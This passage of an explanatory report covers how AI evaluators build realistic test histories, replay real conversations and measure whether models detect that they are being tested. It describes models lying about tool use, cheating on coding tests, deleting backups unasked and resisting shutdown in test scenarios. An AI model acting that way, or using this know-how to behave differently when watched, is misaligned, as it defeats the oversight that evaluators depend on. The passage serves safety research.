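Imitation is harder when the history contains misconduct. The tested model is likely to be the best imitator, but a well-trained model may refuse to write a scene in which it steals its own weights. An evaluator could have a more willing model write the misconduct, as in the continuation test, and give it samples of the tested model's ordinary agent runs to imitate. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works. The published results cover only a few sentences about everyday preferences.

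### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids invented scenes altogether. OpenAI introduced the method in December 2025 under the name production evaluations, and Williams and colleagues developed it further in 2026. They work in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
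3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unknown kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous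 model.

Replay also avoids raising suspicion, at least when a model continues its own conversations, as the earlier comparison with GPT-5.2 showed.

Privacy limits what OpenAI can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about how models behave on a company's private server, where the disk-space agent would work.

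Outside evaluators don't have even this data. As a public substitute, the researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Evaluators use synthetic histories mainly for situations rarer than that, so replay can't replace synthetic histories for those situations.

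### When the history needs a working server

A replayed chat needs nothing outside the conversation to continue, but a replayed agent run needs a server in the same state as before. Suppose an evaluator wants to restart a real disk-space run from just before the agent deleted the first backup. The customer's server has changed since then, and an unreleased model shouldn't have access to it anyway.

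Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tool replies instead. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, in which GPT-5.4 had written the original messages and GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn. The simulator could draw on four kinds of real material:

- the original run, so that it could return the same reply to the same command;
- a copy of the code from the time of the run, on which it could execute commands;
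- a database of earlier commands and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

A checker based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared history with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of extra material, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Because both endings followed the same history, this test shows that the new tool replies were convincing, but not whether GPT-5.5 would have recognised the earlier messages as another model's work.

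Simulation quality strongly affects the measured rates. In the ChatGPT experiment, the worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the real product.

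### Turns by an older model

The earlier replies in a replayed conversation are still off-policy for an unreleased model, meaning that a different model wrote them, although replies from a model in the same family are probably more familiar to it than replies from a rival model.

Williams and colleagues measured how much the source of a conversation mattered by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and others it had begun itself, using the same test setup. The estimated rate of each kind of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of at most about 2.5. Authorship accounts for only part of this difference, because users may also have asked the two models for different things.

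Their data also provide some evidence that a model can take over a predecessor's real conversation without becoming noticeably more suspicious. GPT-5.4 stated in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 times per 100,000 in real use after release. However, the counts are small, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

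*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) includes a small test with two models that differ more from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each went through ten simulated coding tests, and both then judged how easily they could tell the tests from real coding sessions. Neither judge's verdicts differed notably between the two models' runs. If Sonnet 4.5 had treated another model's writing as a sign of a test, it should have found the DeepSeek runs easier to pick out. But it read the runs as documents, not as its own past, so the result may not apply to a synthetic history.

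### Simulating the run from the first step

An evaluator can have the tested model write all the assistant turns during the test, so none of them contain text from another source. The evaluator then has to simulate a believable environment throughout the run. Petri works this way, with an auditor model playing the user and inventing the tool replies. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so its realism affects many published safety results.

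To make Petri's test runs more realistic, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imitated Claude Code. They intercepted the requests it sends to Anthropic's API, then gave the tested model similar instructions, tools and handling of long contexts. Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting runs less test-like than ordinary Petri runs 74% of the time.

Most models did worse than chance at telling ordinary tasks in this setup from real sessions, but they may still be able to detect a difference. A model that is reliably wrong is responding to a real difference and misinterpreting it, and a better model could use the same clue correctly. Scores only slightly below 50%, however, could be due to chance.

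Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two further measures. A classifier checks each auditor message and invented tool reply before the tested model receives it, and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible. Staff rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting remarks that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the run.

On Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic developed these measures by trying to reduce what models said about being tested, and had no firm evidence on how much they reduced recognition that models didn't voice. Ivanov, who built a separate set of realistic tests called LURE, found Petri's measures quite good at reducing stated awareness, but less convincing when models had to judge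 the transcripts directly.

Real material also helps here. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system messages, tool definitions and code, and tested the effect on five scenarios that tempted a model to cheat. Each scenario contained a bug, a software test that no honest fix could pass, and an instruction not to change the tests. A judge then compared each run with real coding sessions. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 4.6% of pairs without the added material and 32.8% with it, so it still identified the simulated run about two thirds of the time.

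The extra material did little to make runs look real in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The judge almost never mistook those runs for real ones, even when the auditor had real code. A more detailed scenario raised the share it mistook for real to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes a later version of Petri with an add-on called Dish, which imitates real deployment conditions.

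### Realism can change what the test measures

Making a test more realistic can change what it measures. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that the likely reason was that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came late and among ordinary details. In the disk-space test, an evaluator might put the second backup among hundreds of folders. If the agent never finds it, the run counts as safe even though the agent had no chance to delete it.

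Discarded attempts can also make a test look more realistic than it is. Petri's auditor can rewind a run to an earlier point and try again, and often does so after the model refuses or says it is being tested. Each attempt is called a branch. The model may voice no suspicion in the last branch only because the auditor abandoned the branches where it did. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last branch, for any branch, and for the average over all branches. Kissane and colleagues judged only the last branch.

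Greater realism has so far had little effect on the rate of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic coding tests, and most models in the Petri 2.0 comparison misbehaved at similar rates before and after the changes. Suspicion may have had little influence on those models, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

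### Detectors that improve

A common objection to all these methods is that they work only against weak detectors. An evaluator adjusts a history until today's models can't tell that it is synthetic, but a better model could still find the remaining differences from a real one. If the next model notices them and deletes fewer backups, the evaluator may mistake better detection for better safety.

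There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. The judges that Kissane and colleagues tried differed greatly in how well they could spot a test. The checker that failed to identify OpenAI's simulated tool replies was based on GPT-5.4, which is older than the model under test. OpenAI made a similar point in a statement on 3 December 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company said that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment that convinced one generation may look artificial to the next. It added that even replayed real conversations can be recognizable as tests if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

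Realism is still worthwhile despite this objection, because evaluators can measure how well models still detect scripted histories and repeat the measurement for every new model. They should use the tested model itself as one detector and the strongest available model as another, and give both as much help as possible. The disk-space evaluator could mix scripted histories with genuine runs, explain how prefilling works, let the model reason and then ask it to tell them apart. A separate set of runs without any questions would show whether the model mentions scripting unprompted.

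Evaluators can also compare a test directly with real use. Infobae describes a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

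The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why they did worse. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred what the test measured, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers say they matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, the result shows that an unrealistic test can make a model look less safe than it is, so making tests more realistic won't always raise the unsafe-action rate.

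### What a near-chance result allows

Detection scores can be turned into a limit on how much a synthetic history distorts behaviour. Let A be the balanced accuracy of the best possible detector, one that sees a single history at a time and decides whether it is genuine. Then:

|unsafe-action rate with genuine histories − rate with synthetic histories| ≤ 2A − 1

This holds because the agent's own behaviour can serve as a detector. In the earlier invented example, the disk-space agent deleted a second backup in 9% of runs with its own history and 3% of runs with a synthetic one. A detector could guess "genuine" whenever the agent deleted the backup and "synthetic" otherwise. It would be right for 9% of the genuine histories and 97% of the synthetic ones, a balanced accuracy of 53%. So a six-point gap in deletion rates can exist only if some detector can reach at least 53%.

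A detector can therefore score close to chance even when synthetic histories change the model's behavior substantially. In this example, it scores 53% even though the synthetic history cuts the deletion rate by two thirds. Small samples also make the score imprecise. With 100 genuine and 100 synthetic histories, the 95% margin of error on balanced accuracy is about seven points, so a detector that scored exactly 50% could have a true accuracy of 57%, which would allow a 14-point gap between the deletion rates for genuine and synthetic histories. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 530 histories of each kind.

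The limit also applies to the best possible detector, but evaluators can only test the detectors they have. A high score proves that a history is recognisable, but a low score may only mean that those detectors missed the signs. Where genuine runs exist, comparing their unsafe-action rates directly with those from scripted histories is more informative, and the controls described earlier can then help explain any gap.

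### What to report

The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Readers need several separate measurements to do this for a test with a synthetic history. The table uses invented figures to show what an evaluator might publish for the disk-space test, with 500 runs in each condition.

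| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of each turn | The tested model wrote messages 1–14 in a real run. It then wrote replacements for messages 15–18 from five samples. A language model invented the tool replies to those four messages. Hidden reasoning ends at message 14. |
| Raw request | Full text sent to the API, for a random sample of 20 runs |
| Detection | "Not me" for 31% of edited histories and 6% of genuine ones; balanced accuracy 62.5% |
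| Resistance | Left the second backup alone in 97% of edited runs |
| Spontaneous disavowal | Said without being asked that it had not written the earlier messages in 1% of edited runs |
| Test suspicion | Mentioned a test in 22% of edited runs and 8% of genuine ones; said yes when asked afterwards in 40% and 10% |
| Unsafe-action rate | Deleted the second backup in 3% of edited runs (95% interval 1.8–4.9%) and 9% of genuine ones (6.8–11.8%) |
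| Opportunity | Listed the folder with the second backup in 96% of edited runs and 97% of genuine ones |
| Discarded runs | None; no rewinding |

A report should state the source of every part of the history, including tool replies and hidden reasoning, because any part can reveal an edit. It should also name the models involved. The word "synthetic" alone could mean anything from four rewritten messages to a whole run generated by another developer's model.

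Wang and colleagues recommend checking the raw request for leftovers such as the hidden tags that Opus 4.5 noticed. The check takes little time and needs no extra runs. Evaluators should compare the raw requests for genuine and edited histories, since a tag that appears in both can't be used to tell them apart.

Measuring whether a model can detect scripted histories requires genuine ones for comparison, which evaluators often lack for serious misconduct. In that case, they can report how often the model answers "not me", state that the false-positive rate is unknown, and add a measurement on milder misbehaviour that the model really committed. They should also publish the exact question they asked, since detection depends heavily on its wording.

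Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, since either can occur without the other. Spontaneous disavowal needs to be reported separately too, because it is closer to what happens in a test that doesn't ask the model about its history.

Evaluators should measure whether a model suspects a test in at least two ways, by what it writes during the task and by what it answers afterwards. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers its own measures of evaluation awareness imperfect. Evaluators should use separate copies of the run to ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested and whether it wrote the earlier turns attributed to it, since either question could influence the answer to the other.

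Evaluators should report the unsafe-action rate for each condition, along with the number of runs and different starting histories behind it. In the example, if an evaluator published only the 3% rate, readers could not tell that the same agent deleted the backup three times as often when it had written the history itself.
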